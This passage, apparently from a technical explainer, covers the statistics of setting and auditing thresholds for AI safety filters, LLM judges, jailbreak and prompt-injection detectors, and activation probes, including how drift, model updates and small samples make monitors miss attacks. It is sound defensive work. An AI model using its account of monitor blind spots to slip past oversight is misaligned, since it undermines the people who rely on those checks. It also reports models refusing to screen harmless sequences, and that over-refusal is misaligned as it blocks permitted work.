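Feng and colleagues also derive a condition, for large samples, under which the judge makes the test more likely to pass a good model. With a 25% limit and a true failure rate of 20%, the judge described above helps. With a 5% limit and a true rate of 2%, the operator would do better to use the human labels alone, unless the judge's FPR is below about 0.5%. At higher FPRs, estimating the judge's error rates from the human labels makes the judge-based test less precise than counting the failures in those labels.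 *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines the same two kinds of data but adds limits on how inaccurate the judge can be, which is useful if the operator has grounds for them.

A judge is especially unreliable for measuring rare misses. In the traffic example above, at most one unflagged request in 20,000 could be harmful. A judge with an FPR of 1% would mislabel about 200 harmless requests as harmful for each one that was actually harmful. Its raw count would be almost useless for estimating the miss rate, though it could still produce a shortlist for people to read. The test by Feng and colleagues also uses a normal approximation, so its stated failure probability is only approximate for finite samples, and they warn that it may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

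*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) gives an exact method for yes-or-no errors. It sums two upper bounds, one on the error rate according to the model's labels, measured on the large set, and one on the rate of errors those labels miss, measured on the human-labelled set. Suppose an operator wants at most 5% of the exchanges in a red-team collection to be both harmful and unflagged. The operator has 10,000 model labels and allows a 0.5% chance that the first bound fails and a 4.5% chance that the second does.

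If neither set shows any errors, the operator needs 62 human labels, slightly more than the 59 needed without the model. More model labels cannot lower this minimum, because only human labels can reveal the errors the model misses. The method becomes useful when the filter makes some errors and the model reliably finds them. If 2% of exchanges are harmful and unflagged, and the model misses none of these, about 120 human labels are enough. With human labels alone, the operator would need 234 for an 80% chance of passing.

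This limit covers all exchanges in the collection. If half of them are harmful, a 5% limit allows the filter to miss 10% of the harmful ones. Keeping that miss rate to 5% would require a limit of 2.5%.

Einbinder and colleagues tested their methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An image classifier with about 81% accuracy supplied the missing labels and also scored the possible answers. Simply adding its labels to the human ones broke the guarantee, because the classifier's first choice always scored at least as well as the correct answer. The exact method kept the guarantee, and when there were few human labels, it did better than using those labels alone. A version based on a normal approximation was less cautious, but with 130 human labels it exceeded the error limit in 18% of runs, above the permitted 10%.

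## When live traffic differs from the calibration set

Every guarantee so far assumes the calibration examples come from the same population as live traffic. Operators often calibrate on a public dataset or last quarter's requests, and then the users, attackers or the filter changes.

A larger calibration set doesn't correct for a difference between its examples and live traffic. As the set grows, the observed rate approaches the true rate for the population that supplied the examples. If that rate is 1% and the live rate is 3%, using a million examples will only make the operator more confident in an estimate near 1%.

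In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how this difference affects detectors for jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these prompts, depending on which of four language models it monitored. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone would rarely raise the false alarm rate above about 9%. Calibrating MTK on an equally small set of real users' prompts gave fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold did, so sample size was not the cause.

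The Dolly threshold also made MTK look better at catching attacks. On Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve kinds of jailbreak with that threshold, but 57.0% after recalibration on real users' prompts.

### How far the rate can move

Bista and colleagues give a simple limit on the damage. If a threshold keeps false alarms to α on the calibration population, its false alarm rate on live traffic is at most

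α + ε,

where ε is the total variation distance between the harmless requests in the two populations. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any one set of requests. The requests that the filter flags are one such set, so their probability can't differ by more than ε. The same argument works for misses, using the two populations of harmful requests.

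Suppose a company launches a coding product, and 3% of its harmless requests now contain code, while the calibration set has none. If the other 97% are unchanged, ε is 3%. With a 1% target, the false alarm rate could reach almost 4% if the filter flagged every request containing code.

Operators seldom know ε because they seldom know exactly what has changed. Estimating it from the texts means comparing the probabilities of every possible set of requests, and two samples of real traffic may have almost no texts in common. Comparing the filter's scores is easier and is enough for setting a threshold. But it requires a sample of live requests known to be harmless, and an operator with such a sample could count the false alarms instead.

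The bound can also be very pessimistic. Bista and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise which collection an email came from, and it was right 97.7% of the time. If it did equally well on two collections of the same size, ε would be at least 95%, and the bound would allow almost any false alarm rate. The measured changes were far smaller. With a 1% target and a threshold set on legitimate emails from Enron, a former energy company, BERT had a false alarm rate of 2.1% on 801 legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a public collection for testing spam filters. Part of the excess may be because SpamAssassin's emails are harder, since the rate was 1.1% even when the calibration emails also came from SpamAssassin. GPT-4o's rate reached 1.7% when the two collections were swapped, and Claude's stayed below 1% in both tests.

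Attackers who adapt to a filter, or who keep trying until something gets through, fall outside these guarantees altogether.

### Gao's audit of activation monitors

A threshold can disappoint even when traffic hasn't shifted, and the remedy depends on the cause. Gao tested activation probes on four datasets, each with a different event to predict:

- Models Under Pressure: whether an input describes a high-stakes situation
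- LASR: whether a model is about to refuse a request
- AgentDojo: whether an agent that has just read a planted instruction will carry it out
- ST-WebAgentBench: whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task.

A unit counts as harmful here if the event happens and harmless if it doesn't. Gao set thresholds with the rank rule at 95% confidence, for false alarm limits of 5% and 10%, and tested each threshold on separate data. The table gives the results for the main probe. Ranking accuracy, usually called AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful unit scores higher than a random harmless one.

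| Dataset | Harmless calibration units | Ranking accuracy | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit | Upper bound on false alarms at 10% limit | False alarms on test at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 94% | 50.0% | 64.6% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| LASR | 372 | 93% | 71.9% | 77.8% | 9.9% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 80% | 5.3% | 52.6% | 8.9% | 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 87% | no threshold | no threshold | none | none |

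On ST-WebAgentBench, 23 harmless units were too few to certify any threshold, so Gao recorded the result as an abstention. A monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm, so the result could have been misleadingly reported as a false alarm rate of zero.

On Models Under Pressure and LASR, the thresholds kept false alarms within their limits, but the probes missed too many harmful units. No monitor met Gao's requirement of catching at least 80% of them at both limits. Ranking accuracy averages over all possible thresholds, including many with unacceptably high false alarm rates. A strict threshold depends on the few highest harmless scores, which have little effect on that average. Another version of the AgentDojo probe ranked individual attempts correctly 92% of the time, yet at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 harmful cases.

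More calibration data would not have solved this on LASR, because most of the shortfall came from overlapping scores. Removing the margin for chance raised the share caught at the 5% limit only from 71.9% to 74.8%. The margin probably mattered more on Models Under Pressure, where the 5% threshold gave only 1.0% false alarms on the test data. Gao also trained a LASR probe specifically for false alarm rates below 10%. Its ranking accuracy fell from 93.4% to 91.8%, but at the 10% limit it caught 81.1% instead of 77.8%. A similar attempt for the 5% limit made detection worse.

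AgentDojo had enough calibration units to set a threshold for the 10% false alarm limit, but the false alarm rate exceeded that limit on the test data. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores, and the upper bound on its false alarm rate was 8.9%. On the test data, it raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%.

Luck could have affected both the threshold and the test, so Gao accounted for both when calculating the chance of a result this extreme. If all 175 harmless scores are ranked together, 14 or more test cases can score above the fifth-highest calibration score only if at least 14 of the top 18 scores belong to test cases. If both samples came from the same population, every ordering would be equally likely, and an average of about 8 of the top 18 would be test cases. The chance of 14 or more would be 0.17%, or about 1 in 570.

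A difference between the two populations is therefore a much more likely explanation than chance, although the calculation can't identify the difference. The calculation also treats the cases as independent, but some share a user task, which could make extreme results more common than 1 in 570. The unit matters too, because each case covered up to ten attempts by the agent, and a false alarm on any harmless attempt counted. When Gao recalibrated two related monitors for one attempt per case, their false alarm rates were 8.8% and 11.8%, measured on only 34 harmless cases.

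### What should trigger recalibration

A probe reads another model's activations, so updating that model can shift the probe's scores even if the probe, the threshold and the traffic stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate and measured the rate before and after public model updates. It at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Many of these updates turned a base model into a chat model, which is a larger change than most routine releases.

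One update, from the first to the second version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, cut false alarms by about 95% but raised the miss rate from 26.2% to 63.5%. An operator watching only false alarms might have thought the filter had improved. Ranking accuracy moved by less than 0.6 percentage points in all 18 comparisons, so checking it would not have revealed any of these changes.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model often makes a frozen probe unreliable, but quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision, mostly does not. It recommends rechecking the probe by default whenever fine-tuning changes the weights.

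After an update, the operator can restore the false alarm rate without any new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting the threshold again. In the nine comparisons for which Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the average false alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. Measuring the new miss rate still requires labelled harmful prompts.

The same applies to a language model acting as a judge. Bista and colleagues advise recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt, and fixing the whole scoring procedure before collecting the new scores. Changes in traffic call for different work:

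| Change | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| New filter, judge prompt or scoring code, or an update to a model that a probe reads | Rescore stored examples, set the threshold again and recheck both error rates |
| New users, languages or product features | Collect fresh harmless examples and recalibrate |
| New attack technique | Collect examples of it and recheck the miss rate |
| Unexplained change in the share of traffic flagged | Label a sample of flagged requests to find the cause |

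A threshold set to limit misses will probably go out of date before one set to limit false positives. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes malicious traffic as drifting rapidly while benign traffic stays comparatively stable.

Sometimes a new threshold isn't enough. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes recalibration for moderate drift and retraining for drift severe enough to damage the ranking. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a maintenance loop for safety classifiers that use probes. After a warning, the loop tests each proposed repair on held-out examples mixed in the same proportions as the new traffic. It accepts a repair only if detection and overblocking both stay close to their old levels. If no repair passes, it enlarges the test,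 and the last resort is to fine-tune the classifier.

The monitor in that loop detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, but by the time it did, attacks made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. If one request in a thousand is normally harmful, a campaign could multiply that rate many times and still be too small to trigger such a warning.

### Reweighting for a known shift

If the operator knows how the mix of requests has changed, they can correct for it. Each calibration example gets a weight equal to its type's share of live traffic divided by that type's share of the calibration set.

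In the constructed example, suppose 300 of the 400 harmless requests are general questions and 100 contain code, but live traffic is split evenly. Each general question gets a weight of 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, and each code request gets 0.5/0.25, or 2. If all four false alarms at a threshold of 0.80 are code requests, they count as eight, and the estimated false alarm rate rises from 1% to 2%. The uneven weights also make the estimate less precise, as if the set held only about 300 harmless requests. If the calibration set contained no code requests, weighting could not correct for their absence.

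The ordinary binomial bound doesn't apply to weighted counts. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a method for setting thresholds with high confidence when the weights are known. Estimating the weights adds further error.

A change in the share of harmful traffic doesn't affect the false alarm rate or the miss rate, but it does affect measures that combine harmful and harmless traffic. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only the queries they are confident about. When 30% of queries were outside a system's scope, the share of its answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of queries.

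Reweighting relies on changes in the mix of requests, so it can't help when the requests look the same but their correct labels have changed, for example because an innocent phrase has become slang for a drug. In *Available Guardrails*, recalibrating on fresh labels corrected a 5% shift of this kind but roughly halved the share of queries answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system abstained on every query. Monitoring detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

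### Thresholds that adapt

When nobody can say how traffic will shift, the operator can adjust the threshold after each error. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced this approach, and Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that moves the threshold directly. To limit false alarms, the operator makes this update after each harmless request:

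new threshold = old threshold + η · (e − α)

Here e is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets the step size. With α = 1% and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495, and a harmless request that passes lowers it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one harmless request in 100 causes a false alarm.

For scores between 0 and 1, the number of false alarms among the first T harmless requests differs from αT by at most (1 + η)/η, which is 21 here. After 10,000 requests, the observed rate must be between 0.79% and 1.21%, no matter how the traffic has changed.

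This guarantee covers only the long-run average. A filter could raise no false alarms for nine days, flag 10% of harmless requests on the tenth, and still average 1%. The threshold also keeps moving when traffic is stable, so it then performs worse than a well-calibrated fixed threshold. Smaller steps reduce the movement but make the filter slower to respond when traffic changes. Gui and colleagues proved that some of this loss in performance is unavoidable. A method can keep the long-run rate within a margin of its target that shrinks like 1/√T and still do about as well on stable data as ordinary conformal prediction. If the margin shrinks any faster, the method does worse on stable data.

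The updates also depend on labels. Reviewing the flagged requests is nearly enough to measure false alarms, because almost all the others are harmless, but to measure misses the operator has to find the harmful requests that got through. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) examines adaptive methods that receive feedback only on the outputs they release. Such a method can learn how risky a range of scores is only by releasing outputs in that range, so after a shift, violations occur while it learns.

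### Checking every week

An operator may prefer to keep the threshold fixed and check regularly that it still works. Suppose they label a fresh sample of harmless requests each week and issue a warning if the 95% lower confidence bound on the false alarm rate is above the target. If the true rate equals the target, each check has up to a 5% chance of a false warning. Over 52 independent checks, the chance of at least one false warning is up to 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

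Pooling the data from all the weeks so far slows this growth in error but doesn't stop it. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated an ordinary bound with a 10% failure probability. Its failure rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once, but when they rechecked it as data arrived, the chance that it had failed at some point soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the failure probability among the planned checks fixes this but makes each check less sensitive.

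A confidence sequence avoids the problem. It gives a bound at every sample size, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of the bounds are correct. The operator can therefore check the bound after each new label and stop labeling at any point.

E-values give a test the same freedom, using the same kind of betting as the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound. Here the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the false alarm rate is above 1%. After each labelled harmless request, the gambler's money is multiplied by 3 if the filter raised a false alarm and by 0.97/0.99 if it didn't. The game is fair if the true rate is 1%, because 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.97/0.99 = 1, and the gambler loses on average if the rate is lower.

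The operator issues a warning when the money reaches 20 units. As before, the chance of ever warning wrongly is at most 5%, a limit that *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) attributes to Ville's inequality. Five false alarms in the first 100 requests would be enough to trigger the warning, since they would bring the money to about 35 units. If the true rate of false alarms had risen to 3%, the warning would take about 230 to 310 labelled harmless requests on average.

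Podkopaev and Ramdas also avoid warnings about harmless shifts by issuing one only when a lower bound on the live error rate exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Their method tracks the average error rate since deployment, so a recent increase can go unnoticed after a long period with few errors. With equal traffic each month, ten months at 1% and two at 4% average 1.5%. To catch recent changes, the operator can start an additional test every week. If each test has a 1% chance of a false warning, the average time to a false warning is at least 100 weeks.

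An operator who keeps adding calibration examples and recomputing the threshold faces the same problem of repeated looks at the data. Hultberg and colleagues solve it with a larger margin, so that with probability at least 1 − δ every threshold in the series meets its limit. Under their formula, a 5% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 138 examples with no errors, compared with 59 for a single calibration.

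### Why live misses cost more to measure

The operator can estimate the live false-alarm rate by labelling only flagged requests. In the earlier example of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the filter flags 10,000. If 950 of those are harmful, the other 9,050 are false alarms, which is 0.91% of harmless requests. By labelling 500 random flags, the operator could usually estimate this rate to within 0.03 percentage points, because the number of flags is already known and nearly all traffic is harmless.

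A random sample of 500 unflagged requests would almost certainly contain none of the 50 misses, so the operator would learn almost nothing about the miss rate. Confirming a 5% limit takes the roughly 59,000 labels calculated earlier, and a weekly check would need a new sample every week.

Labels from a model can reduce the labeling work for some kinds of error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many model labels with a few true ones in each round and corrects for the model's mistakes. The method's limit on false warnings holds however poor the model is, but a poor model makes real problems slower to detect. Misses this rare, however, will seldom appear among the few true labels in each round.

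The operator can also keep a set of labelled harmful requests and run it through the filter after every update. This needs no new labels and can show whether the filter has become worse at catching known attacks. To learn about new attacks, the operator still has to label unflagged traffic or rely on user reports and other detectors.

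## Checking a published claim about a threshold

Many operators use a filter that someone else calibrated and have only a claim such as "the filter runs at 1% false alarms". They can check that claim with the same arithmetic they would use on their own data, if the source gives a few numbers.

### What to look for

To check a claimed error rate, the reader should:

1. find the number of examples in the class that the rate describes, leaving out any that the developers dropped
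2. find the number of errors among them, or multiply the printed percentage by the class size and round
3. find out which examples the developers used to choose the threshold
4. identify the unit, and count how many units are independent of one another
5. ask whether the examples resemble the traffic the filter will see
6. decide whether the claim is an observed rate, an average guarantee or a high-confidence guarantee
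7. compute the 95% upper bound from the two counts and compare it with the claim.

Two false alarms in 200 harmless requests and 200 in 20,000 both give an observed rate of 1%. The upper bound on the true rate is 3.1% in the first case and 1.1% in the second. If the developers used the same examples to pick the best of many filters, these bounds are too low. If the source doesn't give the class size (here, the number of harmless requests), the reader can't compute a bound and should ask for that number.

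### Two claims that hold up

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. The developers had set the thresholds on other data, mainly WildChat and a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so most of the extra refusals were probably false alarms. If the classifiers alone caused all 19, the upper bound on the increase is 0.56 percentage points. The increase was small, at least for traffic like Claude.ai's at the time.

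The paper's figure for attacks is harder to generalise. The guarded system refused over 95% of the 5,681 jailbreak attempts in the held-out set. But the developers built those attempts around ten questions about chemical weapons, so the set gives much less evidence about other questions than its size suggests.

A reader could also combine two of the paper's results into a claim that neither supports. In over 3,000 hours of testing, no red teamer found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. But they were testing an early prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The 0.38% figure comes from a later system that covered only chemical weapons. A later version with broader coverage had a false alarm rate of about 1.74%, and the red teamers never tested it.

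A much smaller claim also passes the check. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, uses a text filter to find responses in which a model refused to answer. The filter flagged 67 responses in one dataset. A reader who didn't know which model had written each one checked them all and found that 63 were refusals. The paper reports this as 94%, with an interval from 85% to 98%, which matches the exact two-sided calculation.

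This figure is the share of flags that were correct, not the false alarm rate, and it describes only Llama 3.1. All 63 refusals came from that model. The filter raised one flag each for Gemma 3 and Mistral, and both were wrong.

### Zero errors read as a zero rate

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tests fifteen detectors that look for prompt injections in the text an AI agent's tools return. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a language model. This produced outputs known to be harmless, and Liu then planted attacks in some of them.

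A detector from Horizon-Labs had a false alarm rate of 0.0% on AgentDojo and caught 100.0% of the attacks on τ-bench. The possible error rates depend on what the reader counts:

| Units counted | Number | Errors | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless AgentDojo outputs | 339 | 0 | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks | 97 | 0 | 3.0% |
| τ-bench outputs containing an attack | 584 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Different attack instructions on τ-bench | 62 | 0 | 4.7% |

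Counting false alarms by task is better than counting them by output, because one flagged output can stop the agent from finishing its task. On τ-bench, the published percentages correspond to 11 false alarms in 1,533 outputs, each in a different task, which would stop 1.6% of the 675 tasks. For misses, counting attack instructions is safer, because the 584 outputs reuse 62 instructions.

Liu uses bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data. The method fails when no errors were observed, because every resample also has none and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

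The detection rates "at 1% false alarms" also need checking. Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to evaluate it, and notes that this favours the detectors. The 585 harmless outputs in the main AgentDojo comparison appear to be 195 outputs counted three times. An attack changes 144 of the 339 original outputs and leaves the other 195 unchanged. Liu repeated the replay with three attack templates, which gives the published totals of 432 attacked and 585 harmless outputs.

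Identical outputs get identical scores, so the detector can flag only one of the 195 distinct outputs under a 1% false alarm limit. Flagging two would produce six false alarms in 585, just over 1%. One false alarm in 195 puts the upper bound on the false alarm rate at 2.4%. Horizon-Labs's detection rate of 82.2% may therefore come with a false alarm rate more than twice the stated rate.

The source of the examples made the largest difference. At a nominal 1% false alarm rate, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on the BIPIA benchmark but 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, though none of the attacks used in the test. According to Liu, Mozilla.ai relied on BIPIA in a 2025 evaluation when it judged PIGuard effective against attacks of this kind.

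### Total size quoted for class size

*BioFirewall* (2026) tests language models as screeners of biological sequences, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. If a model makes no errors on one class, the upper bound on its error rate for that class is 3.0%. Using the combined sample size of 200 would wrongly give 1.5%.

Some models also refused to screen many of the sequences, and the paper leaves those out of both error rates. The table shows the lowest bounds each model could have achieved, if it had made no errors on the sequences it did screen:

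| Model | Harmless sequences screened | Lowest possible bound on false alarms | Toxin stand-ins screened | Lowest possible bound on misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 3.0% | 100 | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63 | 4.6% | 43 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82 | 3.6% | 29 | 9.8% |

*BioFirewall* notes that the rates for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 apply only to the sequences they screened, roughly half of the set, and that both models refused toxins more often than harmless sequences. How to count a refusal depends on what the operator's system does after one. If it blocks the sequence, Sonnet 5 has a false alarm rate of at least 37%, however it classified the sequences it screened.

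Large benchmarks can also have few examples per category. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples in over 400 risk categories. That averages about 250 examples per category, or 125 harmful ones if half are harmful. If a guardrail missed none of the 125, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 2.4%, which is too high to support a 1% limit.

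Kang and colleagues find that performance varies widely across categories, but chance would produce some of that variation. If a guardrail's true detection rate were 70% in every category, its observed rates would still range from about 58% to 82% across 400 categories with 125 harmful examples each. Actual category sizes differ from the average, so an operator who cares about one category needs that category's count. Language models wrote the examples from about 1,000 safety rules, so examples from the same rule may be closely related.

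### Figures that are not comparable error rates

Some published numbers can be mistaken for error rates. An F1 score, for example, combines precision and recall. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores to three decimal places for guardrails from several companies, including the authors' employer, Enkrypt AI. Enkrypt's product scores 0.920 on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, but this does not mean that it wrongly flags 8% of them.

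If every prompt in the set is harmless and the guardrail passes a share s of them, the weighted F1 score they use is

2s / (1 + s).

A score of 0.920 then means the guardrail passes 85% of the prompts and wrongly flags 15%. Microsoft's Azure guardrail scores 1.000 on the same set, but the results table omits the number of prompts. With no errors, the upper bound on the rate of wrong flags would be 9.5% for 30 prompts and 0.1% for 3,000.

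A margin of error can mislead in a similar way. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reports that one detector caught 67.5% of unsafe examples at 5% false alarms, with a margin of ±0.0 points. The margin describes how much the result changed over five random seeds, which control the random choices made in fitting the detector. It doesn't include the uncertainty from testing on one particular set of examples, or the effect of a change in traffic. When Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two new sources, false alarms ranged from 12% to 92% across six models. Recalibrating with 1% of the new harmless data and 1% of the unsafe data reduced them to at most 4.1%.

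Two rates can also have different units. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for their newest classifiers in December 2025 and compared it with the 0.38% from the earlier Anthropic paper. The 0.05% is a share of queries, while the 0.38% is an increase in the share of conversations refused. Their own implementation of the earlier design refused 0.073% of queries, so refusals per query fell by about a third, rather than the almost nine-tenths that comparing 0.05% with 0.38% suggests.

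The choice of unit can create an apparent difference between groups of users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) counts a conversation as showing an emotional cue if the classifier detects it in any message, so long conversations collect more false positives. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they can appear to show more of these cues even if the rate per message is the same. The study adjusts its scores to reduce this bias.

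### Rankings based on a few failures

Cunningham and colleagues also rank four classifier systems by how often red teamers found a serious vulnerability. The upper bounds in this table treat each query as an independent attempt:

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | 95% upper bound per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
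| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Production system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.024 |

The production system has the lowest observed rate of the four, and the paper calls it the most robust. But the upper bound on its rate is higher than the rate observed for the earlier design. If those two systems were equally vulnerable, the production system would do this well or better about 15% of the time.

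The true uncertainty is probably larger, because queries aren't independent. Red teamers spend hours refining one idea, so a single successful attack may follow thousands of related queries. The developers also changed the questions and the rewards between some rounds. The production system may well be the most robust, but we can't establish that from one vulnerability in it compared with two or five in the others.

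### Testing a guarantee by repeated calibration

A high-confidence guarantee is harder to check than an observed rate. If one threshold misses its target, it may just be one of the failures that δ allows. A developer with a large labelled collection can test the guarantee by treating the collection as the whole population:

1. draw a calibration set at random and run the complete procedure on it
2. calculate the chosen threshold's true error rate over the whole collection
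3. repeat with fresh draws, and count how often the error rate exceeds its target
4. compare that count with δ, using the binomial distribution.

*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a system that finds documents matching a description. A small language model first reads extracts from a document and answers if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, it reads the full document and answers if its confidence is above a second threshold. The system sends the remaining documents to GPT-5.5, a much more expensive model. The procedure sets both thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, the final answers agree with GPT-5.5's on at least 90% of documents.

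They calibrated the system 20 times on each of 13 tasks and counted how often agreement fell below 90%:

| Task | Failures | Calibrations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find dialogues that end in a cancellation | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| Find dialogues that end with no flight available | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| The other 11 tasks | 0 | 220 | 0% |
| All tasks | 9 | 260 | 3.5% |

The guarantee applies to each task separately, so the pooled rate of 3.5%, though below the permitted 5%, doesn't show that the guarantee holds for every task. If the failure rate for the cancellation task were 5%, six or more failures in 20 would happen about once in 3,000 tests. Even allowing for 13 tasks, the chance that any of them would do this badly is at most 0.4%. The three failures on the other task are less surprising, with a chance of about 8%.

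He and colleagues acknowledge that pooled results can't establish a guarantee for each task, and that their current results "do not establish empirical validity of the certificate". An earlier account of the experiment gave only three failures in 260, at most one per task, and they need the logs of individual runs to resolve the conflict. Their released code also differs from the procedure in the paper. For one dataset, the paper gives a minimum of 119 error-free labels for certification, while the code requires 125.

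Other numbers in the table fit the higher count better. On the cancellation task, agreement with GPT-5.5 averaged 90.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. If the results roughly follow a normal distribution, about 30% of calibrations, or six in 20, should fall below 90%. A shortage of labels is unlikely to be the cause, since each calibration on this task used about 3,600. The theorem may still be correct if the experiment broke one of its assumptions or the code doesn't implement it properly.

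The 11 tasks without a failure don't confirm the guarantee either. After no failures in 20 calibrations, the 95% upper confidence bound on a task's failure rate is 13.9%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most 5% takes 59 calibrations without a failure. Twenty calibrations can expose a badly broken guarantee, but they would usually miss one that fails 10% of the time.

Repeated calibration also tests only the developers' claim, which here is about agreement with GPT-5.5 across all documents together. GPT-5.5 can be wrong. Few dialogues end in a cancellation, so the system could miss many cancellations and still reach 90% agreement. On that task its accuracy was 90.7%, but its F1 score, averaged equally over the two classes, was only 0.594. He et al. state that the guarantee doesn't cover performance on the rare class.

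### How common these mistakes are

There appears to be no study of how often people misread the error rates of safety filters in these ways. The closest work may be two catalogues of pitfalls in security research that Liu cites, by Arp and colleagues (2022) on machine learning and by Evertz and colleagues (2026) on language models, which cover related problems such as data leakage and unsuitable metrics. To measure how common the mistakes are, researchers would need to check a random sample of published claims, because examples chosen to illustrate errors will make the errors look more common than they are.
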